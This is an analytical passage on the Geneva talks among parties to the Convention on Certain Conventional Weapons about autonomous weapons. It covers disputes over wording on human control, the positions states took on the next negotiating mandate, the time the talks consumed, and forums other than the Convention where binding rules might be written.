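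Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to human judgement and control "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It read "must" in the text as referring only to duties that a state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would carry out legal reviews only as its own obligations require. It also rejected the idea that the group's work could be a step towards a binding treaty.

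Two days earlier, Turkey had asked for a clause in the report itself saying that the elements create no new rights or obligations. The chair compared softening the verbs and also adding a disclaimer to wearing both a belt and braces. Turkey settled for its own statement and for some qualifications in the report's recommendations, which it called essential.

The statement expresses one government's view, but that government's consent was necessary. Other large military powers held fairly similar views. The United States praised the paragraphs on control for explaining how judgement and control help people comply with humanitarian law. Russia called human control an important element of compliance but said that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.

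In Horowitz and Scharre's terms, the expert group agreed on something closer to a principle for obeying existing law than to a separate rule. A government that already believes it may lawfully send a drone to hunt tanks for 40 minutes without contact could accept the report without changing its practice.

The text may still have some effect. Ukraine argued that a paragraph on legal reviews could help develop an emerging standard, partly because some states outside Additional Protocol I already conduct good reviews while some parties to it conduct none. Britain expected lawyers and engineers to keep discussing the principles elsewhere. Turkey evidently thought the text might have an effect, since it also put on record that the text should not count as evidence of customary law, which can bind states without a treaty.

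### The contest over the next mandate

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue. The positions below come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

| State | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol |
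| South Africa | A negotiating mandate, but only within the Convention |
| Switzerland | Negotiations on a binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding parts |
| Panama | A new protocol, or else no more than five days of meetings |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but it would work for any mandate that could win consensus |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate", with no position on legal force |
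| United States | Several years, more sessions and expert subgroups |
| India | Time for further deliberation and for exchanging national practice |
| Russia | A new mandate for discussion, without additional restrictions or prohibitions |

Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive limits and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States did not rule out an instrument but wanted to spend more time on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. India warned against stigmatising new technology, whereas many supporters of a ban hope to stigmatise the weapons they want to prohibit.

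On 29 October the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but it did not change the procedure in Geneva, where a single party can block a mandate.

At the Review Conference in November, a group of seven states, Peru, and the United States each put forward a different proposal. Løvold reported that the Peruvian diplomat who chaired the committee responsible for the subject proposed concluding treaty talks by 2028. The mandate that states adopted on 21 November also gives them two years to write a text, but leaves open whether the text will be binding. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline and a text to draft, and Russia did not have to agree to new legal limits.

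The standard was easier to agree on than a ban, in that states reached consensus on wording about human control but could not agree even on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They reached that consensus by settling for a standard that several of them think adds nothing to existing law.

### Thirty days of meetings

The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, ten a year. If 80 delegations had each sent two people to every meeting, they would have spent 4,800 working days there, or about 20 years of work for one person, not counting preparation and the informal consultations. At the same pace, the new mandate would add 20 days of meetings and bring the talks to their fourteenth year.

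Diplomats have little time to meet under the Convention. The parties cut their November 2025 annual meeting from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, without a general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. They used part of the meeting to schedule more talks on autonomous weapons.

Delegates could have used the same 30 days to compare how their governments test and review new weapons, write rules for software that recommends targets, or return to the proposed limits on anti-vehicle mines that failed in 2006. Some technical work did take place alongside the talks. UNODA lists four workshops in the final week at which the UN's disarmament research institute took delegates through realistic scenarios and asked how the law applied. The workshops started at 8:30 a.m., before the day's negotiations over wording.

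The question of a ban probably wasn't why this took so long. The mandate did not ask the group to decide on one, and campaigners' demands for one hardly delayed the work. Human Rights Watch told the group that a prohibition on weapons that target people could "wait for negotiations". The long disputes of the last week were about the standard itself: what a commander must be able to predict, when an engineer's changes require a new review, and whether states must investigate mistakes.

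The possibility of a treaty did make those disputes harder, though. Turkey fought over "must" and "shall" partly because it did not want the text to become the basis of a binding instrument. A government that suspects a document will become a protocol has to treat every sentence as a future obligation, so it is less free to accept generous wording than if it were sure the document would remain advice. Some of the detail about control might have survived if nobody had been asking for a treaty.

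Campaigners reply that talks aimed at anything below a protocol are "a meaningless waste of resources". Several governments made a similar point more diplomatically in September. Austria thought that another mandate for discussion would not solve any of the issues left over from the last week. Switzerland did not want "more of the same". Panama doubted that a group that repeated the discussions of the past ten years would be worth its cost, so it proposed the five-day limit.

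"Meaningless" is too strong a word for these talks. Although they had no treaty mandate, they produced the first description of these weapons that the Convention's parties have agreed on, and they got Russia, China and the United States to accept that lawful use requires human control and judgement. But the campaigners have a good point about legal force. Defenders of non-binding talks usually hope states will accept stronger content if it doesn't bind them. In Geneva the content became weaker anyway, because nobody could be sure the text would stay non-binding.

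Ireland suggested leaving the choice between "should" and "must" to future negotiations. That was sensible with three days left, but delegates can hardly choose until they know what kind of document they are writing. Because states again did not decide in November whether the document would be legally binding, they will probably spend part of the next two years on the same arguments. A clear decision either way would save time. But negotiating a protocol would not remove anybody's veto, and the governments that struck out "predictable" in September could do so again.

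### Other places to write the rules

According to SIPRI, one of the most prominent criticisms of the expert group is that deciding by consensus has let some participants block progress. Supporters of binding rules have several ways around this, each with a different drawback.

Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore also raises the idea. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted are a majority, so they could perhaps begin negotiations over Russia's objections. But states have always adopted the Convention's protocols by consensus, so the conference would probably face the same vetoes when it tried to adopt the new one.

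No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its membership is much larger than the Convention's. It can also consider policing and human rights, which the Convention leaves out because it covers only armed conflict. The Assembly has held informal consultations on autonomous weapons, where Robert in den Bosch gave a briefing on the work in Geneva (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). A resolution would not bind anyone, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty by majority vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which voted to adopt it.

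A smaller group could also negotiate by itself, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997. The 76 states that want negotiations could include the rules they could not get in Geneva, such as a prohibition on weapons that target people, but the military powers whose weapons matter most would be absent. The usual argument for staying with the Convention is that those powers take part in its talks. This helps other states learn what they will accept, but it doesn't ensure that they will be bound, since a protocol binds only the states that choose to join it.

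Leaving the Convention would divide the supporters too. South Africa wants a treaty but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could fragment them and deepen the divisions between states. South Korea and India had similar fears, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Diplomats who had to attend two sets of meetings would have less time for each, which would most affect countries with small missions in Geneva and New York.

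A non-binding text would be the quickest option, and the September report is nearly one already. It has wider support than the American declaration of 2023, because China and Russia accepted it. States could add practical work to it without settling its legal status. Britain and India favour voluntary exchanges about legal reviews, and the United States wants states to share how they carry out their obligations. Such exchanges might teach a country with little experience how to test a drone before buying it. But they would depend on what each government chose to disclose. The United States proposes more openness but does not publish the decisions of its own senior review.
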